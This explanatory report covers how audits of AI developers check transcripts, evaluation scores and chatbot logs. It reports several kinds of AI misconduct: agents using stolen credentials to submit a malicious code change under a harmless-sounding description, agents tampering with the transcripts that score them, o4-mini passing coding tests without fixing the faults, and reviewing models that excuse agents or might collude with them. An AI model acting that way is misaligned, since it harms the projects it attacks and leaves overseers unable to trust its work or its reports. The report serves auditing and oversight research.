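Readers of a published audit usually see much less than the auditor did. OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. It put the paraphrases in curly braces and used angle brackets within them where it was unsure what the agent had meant.

A paraphrase is weaker evidence than a quotation when the exact wording matters. In one of METR's paraphrases, an agent calls other agents' activity against Hugging Face malicious and decides to avoid it. Readers cannot tell whether "malicious" was the agent's word or METR's, so the paraphrase does not prove that the agent recognised wrongdoing.

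OpenAI also removed details of how often the agents' software environments reset and how the agents studied this. METR warned that it may have rounded the published counts in a way it deliberately did not describe. METR judged that the missing details were not material to understanding the incident.

METR's general statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions carries some weight because the people who wrote it had seen the full text. But they also negotiated the redactions, and METR says its work depends on good relationships with companies. A second auditor could have made the same statement more independently.

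After an earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR staff member Sato gave readers more information by listing what METR had redacted from its report: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He added that none of this affected the conclusions. Readers still had to trust METR on that point, but they knew what kinds of evidence they were missing.

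### AI readers in the OpenAI investigation

AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of METR's reading at OpenAI, often directing further agents. They searched the whole set twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with transcripts. For each section of a transcript, the model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, then wrote up what they found.

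The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the team did not have time to read much of the output of several searches. It spot-checked what it could, but METR acknowledges that it had to defer substantially to the agents.

Some of the agents' errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The results also depended on how an agent interpreted its instructions. One search found that at least 20% of the agents under investigation had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but METR thinks the search applied the definition too narrowly. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, gave about 50%.

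GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second copy of the model to review the case, and that copy suggested the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change and the agent might have believed the project's owner had approved it too.

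GPT-5.6 Sol itself made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators, particularly since reading so many transcripts of agents colluding might have prompted it to collude too. METR noticed no lies but is not confident that it would have caught them.

METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but says that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Auditors of large incidents will face the same choice, so they need to know how often their AI readers are wrong.

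### Using several models and confirming what they find

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used AI models to look for cheating in its own tests of AI agents. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three models rated their confidence, from 1 to 10, that each transcript showed a particular kind of cheating. The models were given written definitions, with examples of what did and did not count. CAISI averaged the ratings and reported cases with an average of at least 5.

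Human reviewers then confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. Such cheating was mostly rare. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the fault. Someone reading 20 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 19% chance of seeing any of the five. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also says that spot checks may not catch infrequent behaviour.

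Averaging reduces the effect of one model's mistakes, but it can also discard a correct finding. If one model gives a transcript a 10, meaning the agent certainly cheated, and the other two flag nothing and count as zero, the average is 3.3 and the case goes unreported. An auditor looking for a rare and serious act should have a person read every transcript that at least one model flags. CAISI did something similar while developing its system. It began with deliberately overzealous reviewers and removed the false alarms by hand.

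CAISI's reviewers became more reliable when CAISI told them whether the agent had passed the task and how the task's designers had meant agents to solve it. An auditor could likewise tell AI readers which systems an agent had permission to use, which might make them less willing to accept the agent's excuses. The auditor should take these permissions from the agent's original instructions, because an explanation the developer writes afterwards could make misconduct look authorised.

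When people confirm each reported case, they remove false alarms but do not learn how many cases the models missed. CAISI warns that some may remain. The missed cases are probably the less obvious ones, since *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* reports that AI readers show more promise with explicit signs of cheating than with subtle ones.

### Measuring how many bad records readers miss

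The most direct way to test the readers is to plant known bad records among the real ones. After checking the hashes, the auditor adds 50 staged bad transcripts in the same format without telling the readers which they are. If the readers find 35, they have recognised 70%. The test should also include harmless transcripts that look suspicious, because a reader that flags everything would find all 50. The auditor removes the planted transcripts before counting the results.

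With 50 planted transcripts, the true recognition rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%, so the chance of finding misconduct in the running example could be between roughly 67% and 81%. If the auditor planted 200 and the readers found 140, the range for the recognition rate would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

The planted transcripts also have to resemble the misconduct the auditor is worried about. Suppose 30 of the 50 are obvious and 20 are subtle, and the readers find all of the obvious ones but only five of the subtle ones. The overall rate is still 70%, but the rate for subtle cases is only 25%. If agents in the real transcripts were trying to avoid detection, the lower figure would be the better guide. The auditor should therefore report the rates for obvious and subtle cases separately.

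Double reading is a way to estimate how many bad transcripts readers miss without using staged records. Two readers go through the same transcripts without seeing each other's results, and the auditor confirms the cases they flag. Suppose the first finds 24 bad transcripts, the second finds 20, and 16 are on both lists. The first reader found 16 of the second's 20, or 80%, and the second found 16 of the first's 24, or 67%. The formula for two overlapping lists gives an estimated total of 24 × 20 ÷ 16, or 30. The readers found 28 different transcripts, so they probably missed about two.

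As with other overlapping lists, the estimate is too low if both readers tend to miss the same things. If three readers each miss 30% of bad transcripts, all three will miss 2.7% if their errors are independent, but up to 30% if they tend to miss the same ones. Two copies of one model are especially likely to make the same errors. METR found that the second copy of GPT-5.6 Sol was even more lenient about the malicious code change than the first.

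A model from another developer is less likely to have the same blind spots and has no obvious connection to the agents under investigation. The developer under audit will probably refuse to send its transcripts to a rival's servers, but the auditor could run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on the developer's premises. Even a weaker model can help if it makes different mistakes. If the first model finds 35 of the 50 planted transcripts and the second finds only 30, including nine that the first missed, together they find 44, or 88%.

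## Checking that reported evaluation results are not the best of many

Developers usually publish evaluation scores without the transcripts behind them, and they can select scores just as they can select transcripts. A developer can test several versions of a model, word the prompt in several ways, offer the model different tools, use a stricter or more lenient grader, or run the same test again. Five versions, three prompts, four sets of tools and two graders give 120 possible results before any test is repeated. If the developer reports only the most favourable result, the score will mislead even if every transcript behind it is genuine and complete.

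Differences in method make scores hard to interpret, even when no one intends to select favorable results. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test with 500 tasks, OpenAI has reported results for 477 tasks. Anthropic's more recent results cover all 500, averaged over five runs for some models and 25 for others. There may be good practical reasons for these choices, but a model that passes 80% of 477 tasks could score anywhere from 76.3% to 80.9% on the full 500, depending on how it does on the other 23.

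### How repeated attempts raise a score

Suppose a model's true score on a test is 70%, and the result of each run varies by chance with a standard error of about 2 points. A test of 525 tasks would vary by about this much if the model had a 70% chance of passing each task. A single run is as likely to score above 70% as below it, but the best of ten runs scores 73.1% on average, even though the model is no better.

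The average gain from reporting only the best attempt is the standard error multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of attempts: 0.56 for two, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. These factors assume that the attempts vary independently. Regrading the same answers with a second grader adds less new variation than a fresh run, so picking the higher of the two scores produces a smaller gain.

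The attempts often differ in quality as well as luck. If ten versions of a model have true scores that also vary by about 2 points, the best result will be about 4.4 points above the average version's true score. On average, half of that lead is real and half is luck. A developer that picks this version has probably made a good choice, but the version's published score will be about 2.2 points too high.

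### When the developer wants a low score

For dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, developers have an incentive to report the lowest score rather than the highest, because a high score may require them to add safeguards or delay a release. Suppose a developer's policy requires extra safeguards at a score of 50%, and the model's true score is 52%. A single run has a 16% chance of falling below the threshold, but the lowest of ten runs has an 82% chance.

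| Runs | Average best score if the true score is 70% | Chance that the lowest run is below 50% if the true score is 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 29% |
| 5 | 72.3% | 58% |
| 10 | 73.1% | 82% |
| 50 | 74.5% | Over 99% |

*Standard error of 2 points for each run*

A developer can also get a low score in one run by giving the model little time, poor tools or a single attempt at each task. The result would be accurate for that setup but would show little about what a determined attacker could do with the model. An attacker can try repeatedly, and a model that succeeds at a break-in 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. For dangerous capabilities, the auditor therefore needs the strongest result, the average, and the number of attempts behind each.

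### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about hand-picked scores concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes, or "battles", into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them work for Cohere, a company whose models are ranked on the site.

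"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 study of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, found that some companies had tested several unreleased versions of a model under code names and published only the score of the version they released. To count these versions, the researchers collected about 5,800 head-to-head comparisons between anonymous models from January to March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. Shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models, it had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, or 43 including those on the separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard. The counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their maker, and a company with no release due that spring would have had fewer versions to test.

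Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private versions' scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. They estimated the possible effect in two ways. One was a simulation in which they drew the versions' scores at random around an average of 1,200 and recorded the highest. The paper is inconsistent about the result, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

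They also submitted the same Cohere model to the site twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. Two identical models would then differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. A company that submitted two copies and kept the better score would gain about six points on average without improving the model. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

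Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they trained a model with a larger share of Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also found that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

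### The operators' reply and later changes

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this. It says that the testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It points out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes. It also objects, correctly, that the size of the simulated gain depends on how widely the researchers chose to spread the scores. LMArena estimates that the gain would be about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink towards zero as new users voted.

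If each score has a standard error of five points, an 11-point gain is about what picking the best of fifty attempts would produce, and picking the best of 27 equally good versions would add about ten points. These gains are far below 100 points, but the experiment with identical models shows that a 17-point difference can make a difference of four places on the leaderboard.

LMArena is also right that fresh votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but the gain from picking the version that best suits the site's voters remains. LMArena regards that gain as a real improvement, and it is one if voters reward the same qualities that customers need. Readers can't judge this without knowing how many versions the company tried and how the others scored.

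Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish every tested version's score permanently, to limit each company to a fixed number of private versions, perhaps three at a time, and to list all retired models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* rules, updated in April 2026, adopt the proposal to list retired models. They also mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. But companies may test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version during testing, and the rules do not require anyone to publish how many versions a company tried.

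### What registration changed in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with selective reporting for longer than AI researchers have. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 trials that drug companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the results published in journals. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of these. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as negative. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. This comparison was possible because the FDA already had a list of the trials.

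Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial publicly before enrolling patients. Researchers usually name the main outcome when they register, so they cannot measure ten outcomes and present the best as the one they had planned to test. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large heart and lung trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when registration had become normal. Registration probably explains part of the fall, but ordinary care also improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to do better.

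Registration did not ensure that researchers published their results or followed their plans. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials whose organisers had a legal duty to post results on the US register within a year. Only 41% had results posted on time, and 64% had results posted at all. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading journals with their registered plans and found that 58 had misreported their outcomes seriously enough to need a correction. On average, each report added about five outcomes without labelling them as new.

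A register works only if someone compares it with the published results and can penalise omissions. AI evaluations need stricter registration than medical trials because one employee can run an AI evaluation in an afternoon and delete the results, while a trial involving hundreds of patients and several hospitals is hard to hide.

### A register of every run

For AI evaluations, the remedy is a run register, a list of every evaluation run that the developer completes before each run starts. The procedure has five steps:

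1. Before a run starts, the software that launches it records the model's hash, the version of the test, the prompt, tools and grader, the number of attempts, and whether the developer intends to publish the result. It gives the run the next number in sequence and sends a hash of the entry to an outsider. It refuses to start a run that has no entry.
2. The auditor compares the register with records of computing use and asks about any difference.
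3. The developer publishes the number of runs it started, finished, stopped and left out of its report, with a reason for each omission and any score the run had produced.
4. The auditor draws runs at random from the whole register, including the dropped ones, and reads their transcripts.
5. The auditor, or another outside body, repeats a random subset of the runs on equipment that the developer doesn't control.

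The second step is to check that the register is complete by comparing it with computing records, much as an auditor can compare a list of transcripts with a cloud provider's bill. This can reveal long runs missing from the register, but a six-minute test would not stand out in the records. An auditor can catch short runs by hosting the questions or the grader on its own server and counting how often the developer uses them.

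Auditors need to pay particular attention to stopped runs, because staff could stop a run when its score looks disappointing and still truthfully say that the report includes every finished run. The auditor can use the recorded time, reason and partial score for each stopped run to check whether the stopped runs had been doing worse than the others.

By reading randomly drawn transcripts, an auditor can find runs that don't match their descriptions in the register, such as runs that used a different prompt. Repeating evaluations independently can reveal that the developer picked the reported scores from runs it never registered. If scores have a standard error of 2 points and each reported score is the best of ten, repeats should come out about three points lower on average. One repeat isn't enough to show this, because two honest runs typically differ by 2.8 points. If the auditor repeats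 five different evaluations once each, the average difference would typically be only 1.3 points if the reports were honest, so a drop of three would be hard to explain as chance. For dangerous capabilities, where a developer may prefer to report low scores, the auditor would look for repeats that come out higher.

Developers may object that they test models constantly during training, and that publishing every result would be impractical and reveal their plans. The register can therefore separate exploratory runs from a final run that the developer commits to publishing. The developer can explore as much as it likes, choose a version, and then run the final test once. If the final test uses new questions, any luck that helped that version get chosen doesn't carry over to its final score, just as fresh votes correct a score on Chatbot Arena. Exploratory runs still need an entry, because otherwise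 the developer could relabel a disappointing final run as exploratory.

### Matching the tested model to the released one

A reported score can be accurate but belong to a model that nobody outside the company can use. In 2025, Meta submitted a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" to Chatbot Arena. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). The version of Maverick that Meta released ranked 32nd that April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's defence that the name included "Experimental" and that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

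The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This can produce a set of scores that no single model achieves. If one version gets 70% on coding and 50% on conversation, and another gets the reverse, reporting the better score on each test makes it look as if one model gets 70% on both.

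Arena now requires companies that release a model early on its site to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release publicly. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can retest it. This gives companies a reason to be accurate, but it still relies on Arena detecting any difference.

An auditor with access to the developer's systems can check more directly that the released model is the one that was tested. At the time of the test, the auditor records hashes of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and of each setting that affects its behaviour, including its standing instructions, tools and safety filters. After release, the auditor computes the same hashes on randomly chosen live servers and compares them. The auditor should repeat this because developers update models after release. If 5% of customers' requests go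 to a different version, checking 59 randomly chosen requests gives a 95% chance of catching at least one.

Sometimes the two versions should differ. A test of dangerous capabilities may use a model without its safety filters, to find out what it could do if someone got around them. In this case only the weights should match, and the report should list the differences in settings. Developers also often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash of the weights. The auditor then needs either evidence of how the developer made the compressed version or a new test of it.

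Comparing scores from outside is a much weaker check. If an auditor gives the tested and released models separate sets of 500 questions, their scores can differ by almost six points by chance, even if the models are identical and score about 70%. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one is more sensitive. The auditor should send the questions from ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer cannot recognise them and direct them to the better version.

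### Evaluations inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter it. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies exactly which software it loaded. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to run evaluations when the developer won't share its model and the auditor won't share its questions.

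Both sides check the enclave's attestation, then encrypt their material and send it to the enclave. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the test software. This statement goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the model inside another enclave, that enclave runs the model only if its hash matches the audited one. It can then attach to each answer a signed statement that the audited model produced it, which would settle the question in the Maverick case of whether the released model is the one that was tested.

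Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype enclave on Amazon's cloud service and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit in the enclave. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. At these speeds, a million-token transcript would take about six days instead of an hour and a half. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as the graphics processor at $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches its costs for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Compression also seems to have lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%, although the two setups differed in other ways.

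Most of the slowdown comes from running the model on a general-purpose processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about fivefold, but note that these processors do not yet support models spread over several chips, as the largest models are. Everyone also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves.

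### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove mathematically that it carried out a computation correctly, without revealing some of the inputs, such as the model's weights. Whoever checks the proof does not have to trust the hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to evaluations. The developer publishes a hash of the weights and, for each test question, an answer and a short proof that a model with that hash produced it. Anyone can check the proofs and recalculate the score.

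The method can also confirm which model a customer is using. The developer answers immediately and creates a proof only if someone challenges the answer. If it cannot prove that the model with the published hash gave that answer, it fails the challenge. Challenging answers at random means the developer has to create fewer proofs, but each challenge verifies only one answer.

Creating a proof is slow. South and colleagues tested a language model with only 250,000 parameters, about 32,000 times smaller than the one in the enclave experiment. Proving a single step, which produces one token, took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and needed a 219-gigabyte file. Checking the proof took 2.69 seconds. Proving a 500-token answer would take about 16 days, though several machines could share the work. Proofs for simpler models are much faster to create, and one for a small image classifier with about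 20,000 parameters took 3.1 seconds.

Specialised methods have since become much faster. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. This is still too slow for agents that produce millions of tokens, but it could be practical for spot checks on short answers.

Neither an enclave nor a proof shows that a run was the only one. A developer could run ten versions of a model through an enclave, or create proofs for ten versions, and publish the most favourable score with valid evidence. It could also test versions outside the enclave until one did well, then carry out a single attested run of that version.

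Keeping the questions secret, as the enclave design allows, makes rehearsal harder. The enclave could deal with repeated runs by requiring a number from the run register before each run and publishing a signed entry at the start and end. A run that the developer abandoned after seeing a bad score would then appear in the log as a start without a result.

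## How courts obtained samples of chatbot logs

A voluntary audit requires the developer's consent, but in a lawsuit the other side can ask a judge to order the company to hand over its records. Two US copyright cases have produced large samples of chatbot logs this way, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. In both cases, the two sides wanted opposite results and had to settle which records to sample and how many.

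### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other news publishers accuse OpenAI of copying their articles to train its models and of letting ChatGPT reproduce them. In May 2024 they asked OpenAI for the conversations related to their content. OpenAI (2025) said in a December 2025 brief that it could not simply search for these because it compresses old conversations and stores them offline, where only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. It would have to decompress billions of conversations to find those that mention the Times. The two sides agreed to work from a sample.

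In May 2025, a year after the publishers' request, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order came too late to preserve conversations that OpenAI had already erased. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order, which ended in September. Anderson Kill, a law firm, reports that the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out deleted chats, temporary chats and the Enterprise version of ChatGPT. If people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall deleted their chats more often than others did, the sample understates how common this use was.

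The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers asked the court for 120 million but eventually accepted 20 million. They had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their works, which would mean 200 to 1,200 in a random sample of 20 million. With 200 relevant conversations, the sample would give the true rate to within about 14% of its value, and with 1,200, to within about 6%. A sample of 120 million would have reduced those margins to about 6% and 2%. The smaller sample could still support a useful overall estimate, but it might contain only a few conversations about any one small newspaper.

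OpenAI gave the publishers a list of conversations with basic details about each, and in August 2025 the publishers sent back their selection of nearly 20 million. OpenAI's brief does not describe how the publishers chose. OpenAI could influence the selection only through what it put on the list, and the publishers could not pick out incriminating conversations because they had not seen the text of any.

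### Search results or the whole sample

In October 2025 the two sides disagreed over how much of the sample the publishers could read. OpenAI proposed to search the sample for agreed terms and for strings of words that also appeared in the publishers' articles, and to hand over only the matches. Software would sort the other conversations into categories and report totals. If the publishers' estimates were right and the search worked well, the publishers would have received 200 to 1,200 conversations.

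In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, and in December she declined to reconsider. She found that conversations containing copied text were relevant to the publishers' claims and that the others were relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. As part of this defence, OpenAI argues that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to the publishers' works. The publishers could test that claim much better with ordinary conversations than with totals from OpenAI's software.

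Sampling theory supports her decision too. Publishers who saw only the matches could not tell how many copies the search had missed. To show that it had missed fewer than 200, they would need to read about 300,000 of the remaining conversations and find no copies. But that is only 1.5% of the sample, so OpenAI could have handed over all the matches and a random 300,000 of the rest, exposing far fewer people's conversations.

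Stein affirmed Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. A district judge may overturn such an order only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law. According to Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, Stein held that Wang did not have to explain why she had rejected the search proposal, because she had adequately explained why she wanted the whole sample. He did not rule that search results are always inadequate.

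### Five million exchanges with Claude

Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 over its use of song lyrics. They wanted to know how often people asked its chatbot, Claude, for lyrics and what Claude answered. The relevant records run from 22 September 2023 to 22 March 2024. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, put the number of records in the hundreds of millions in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* (Chen, 2025).

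In *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen told Anthropic to produce a statistically significant sample of chatbot logs from a six-month period. She also barred it from arguing later that the sample did not represent that period. Otherwise, Anthropic could have supplied a sample and then rejected any unfavourable conclusion the publishers suing it drew from it.

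For the sample-size calculation, both sides accepted Anthropic's assumption that 0.006% of the records were requests for lyrics. They disagreed about how precisely the sample should measure that rate. Anthropic offered one million records, enough to measure the rate to within 25% of its value, or between 0.0045% and 0.0075%. The publishers wanted a margin of 5%, which they said required 24.5 million records.

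In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the publishers argued that a million records would be too few to capture rarer events, such as an Anthropic founder asking Claude for lyrics. Anthropic answered that the publishers' complaint described requests for lyrics as common and said that millions of records contained the word "lyric". It accused them of now treating such requests as extremely rare.

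Anthropic's point is partly valid. If two million of 500 million records were requests for lyrics, the rate would be 0.4%, and a sample of one million would measure it to within about 3% of its value. However, a record that contains "lyric" may be a request to write a new song, so the rate for the publishers' own songs could still be very low. The founder example is a poor argument for a larger sample. Any single request out of the 500 million has a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of five million and about a 5% chance of appearing in one of 24.5 million. Searching the founders' accounts would be a much better way to find it.

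### A faulty citation and the court's compromise

Chen's declaration cited an article in *The American Statistician* to support the 25% margin. The publishers' lawyers found that no article had the title and authors she gave, and told the judge at a hearing in May 2025. In *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, Dukanovic (2025), one of Anthropic's lawyers, explained that she had given Claude a link to a real article and asked it to format the citation. Claude returned the wrong title and authors, and Anthropic's lawyers missed the mistake when they checked. The real article recommends margins between 10% and 50% for rare events, so it does support Chen's figure.

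Van Keulen nevertheless struck the paragraph from the declaration. She wrote in the *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that the mistake undermined the credibility of the whole declaration and that this was a factor in her conclusion. At the hearing, the publishers' expert had accepted margins from 5% to 25%, and Chen from 10% to 50%. Van Keulen chose about 11.3%, near the strict end of the 10% to 25% range that both accepted. This gave a sample of five million pairs, each a prompt and Claude's answer.

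| Sample | Lyric requests expected at 0.006% | Margin, relative to the rate | Rarest behaviour with a 95% chance of appearing at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (Anthropic) | 60 | 25% | 1 in 330,000 records |
| 5 million (court) | 300 | 11.3% | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 24.5 million (publishers) | 1,470 | 5% | 1 in 8.2 million |

Even Anthropic's sample would almost certainly have contained some requests for lyrics, so the parties were arguing about how well they could measure the rate of such requests and how many examples they would get to study.

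The margin of 11.3% applies to a simple random sample, but van Keulen ordered half the pairs to come from the 27 days before the lawsuit and half from the 156 days after it. If Claude had handled the same number of prompts every day, the earlier period would make up half the sample but only 15% of the population. Weighting the two halves to correct for this would give a margin of about 14% for the whole six months, the same as for a simple random sample of 3.3 million. Claude's user base was growing, so the true margin is probably a little wider. However, the equal split makes it easier to compare behaviour before and after the suit, with a margin of about 16% for each period.

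The two courts also used different units. A ChatGPT conversation may contain many prompts and answers, while each Claude record contains one prompt and one answer. Someone reading a single Claude record cannot tell whether the user pasted in the lyrics a few messages earlier or spent an hour trying to get Claude to produce them.

### The publishers' own test prompts

The music publishers could also choose which of their records to show. Their investigators had tested Claude before and after the suit, and by May 2025 the publishers had handed over 4,659 results they relied on. Anthropic argued that these results would mean little if each had taken hundreds of failed attempts, and readers should have the same concern about a developer's best evaluation score. Van Keulen at first refused to make the publishers reveal the other tests, because lawyers' preparations for a case are normally confidential.

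Magistrate Judge van Keulen changed course as it became clear that the publishers meant to use their tests to show that Claude's safeguards failed. In October she ordered them to say how many of their own prompts were in the random sample, how many had produced lyrics, and how many had failed to. In November, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025), she extended the order to about 15,000 other records, which Anthropic had found by searching for particular songs. In December she required the publishers to produce every test they had run since the suit began, whether or not it had succeeded, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) reports.

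Test prompts can also distort the rate a sample is meant to measure. At a rate of 0.006%, the half of the sample from before the suit would contain about 150 requests for lyrics from ordinary users. Another 15 from investigators would raise the apparent rate by a tenth. An auditor who tests a product while also sampling its logs should record which accounts the testers use and exclude their prompts from the estimate.

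The publishers could also have used these prompts to check for missing records, because they knew what their investigators had typed and when. Anthropic's search covered all six months, so the 15,000 records should have included every test prompt from that period that matched the search terms, and Anthropic would have had to explain any missing prompts. Auditors can do this deliberately by sending harmless, recognisable prompts from ordinary customer accounts and later looking for them in the developer's list. If an auditor sends 59 such prompts and finds them all, the auditor can be 95% confident that the list omits fewer than 5% of similar records. This works only if the auditor can use the product and the developer cannot recognise the auditor's accounts, so it would not reveal missing logs from an internal agent.

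### Users' privacy

OpenAI's main objection to producing the whole sample was the privacy of people who were not involved in the case. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) likewise complained that nobody had asked or notified them. OpenAI's process removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but it was not designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical details or confidential source code. OpenAI also pointed out that such data can sometimes be traced to a person. In 2006 AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them from her searches.

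The company cited *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which an appeals court held that a judge should have limited the disclosure of wiretapped calls to relevant ones. It also cited *Nichols v. Noom*, in which a judge had let a company use search terms to narrow down its users' chats. It complained that the Times had so far withheld its own employees' chatbot logs on similar grounds.

Wang called the users' privacy concerns sincere but found the safeguards sufficient. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting what the parties could do with the data. Wang distinguished *Noom* because even unrelated ChatGPT conversations were relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. Reducing the number of logs protects only the people whose conversations were left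 out. The privacy of those in the sample still depends heavily on whether the lawyers and experts obey the restrictions.

Anthropic had offered to produce a full sample of Claude records, so Van Keulen had less to decide about their contents. The publishers also wanted users' names and email addresses. Van Keulen let Anthropic replace these with labels that stayed linked to each user's prompts, as long as it kept a key. The publishers could then see whether 50 requests came from one person or 50 people without learning their names. According to Law360, in August 2025 a judge refused a further request for users' names.

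### What still rested on the companies' word

Neither sampling arrangement included an independent check that the company's list was complete. The news publishers chose from OpenAI's list, and Anthropic drew its sample from data it had assembled itself. The number of Claude records is under seal, so the public cannot compare it with other evidence of how many people used Claude. The publishers' experts in that case could have made the comparison and asked the court for more information if the figures looked wrong.

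OpenAI had less opportunity to bias its sample than Anthropic did. OpenAI's opponents named the conversations they wanted, whereas van Keulen told Anthropic to select pairs at random but did not require a public random value or a witness. Anthropic could have drawn several samples in private and produced the one with the fewest requests for lyrics. The large sample size would have limited the benefit. With 300 requests expected, the lowest count in ten samples would be about 27 fewer on average, or 9%. With the sample of one million that Anthropic proposed, the reduction would have been about 20%.

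Neither arrangement fixed the contents of the records in advance. OpenAI knew which conversations the publishers had chosen before it decompressed them and removed personal details, so it could have changed other passages and attributed the differences to the removal of personal details. The publishers could have detected such changes only with access to the originals, for example by asking for a neutral expert to compare a few hundred randomly chosen conversations with the stored versions.

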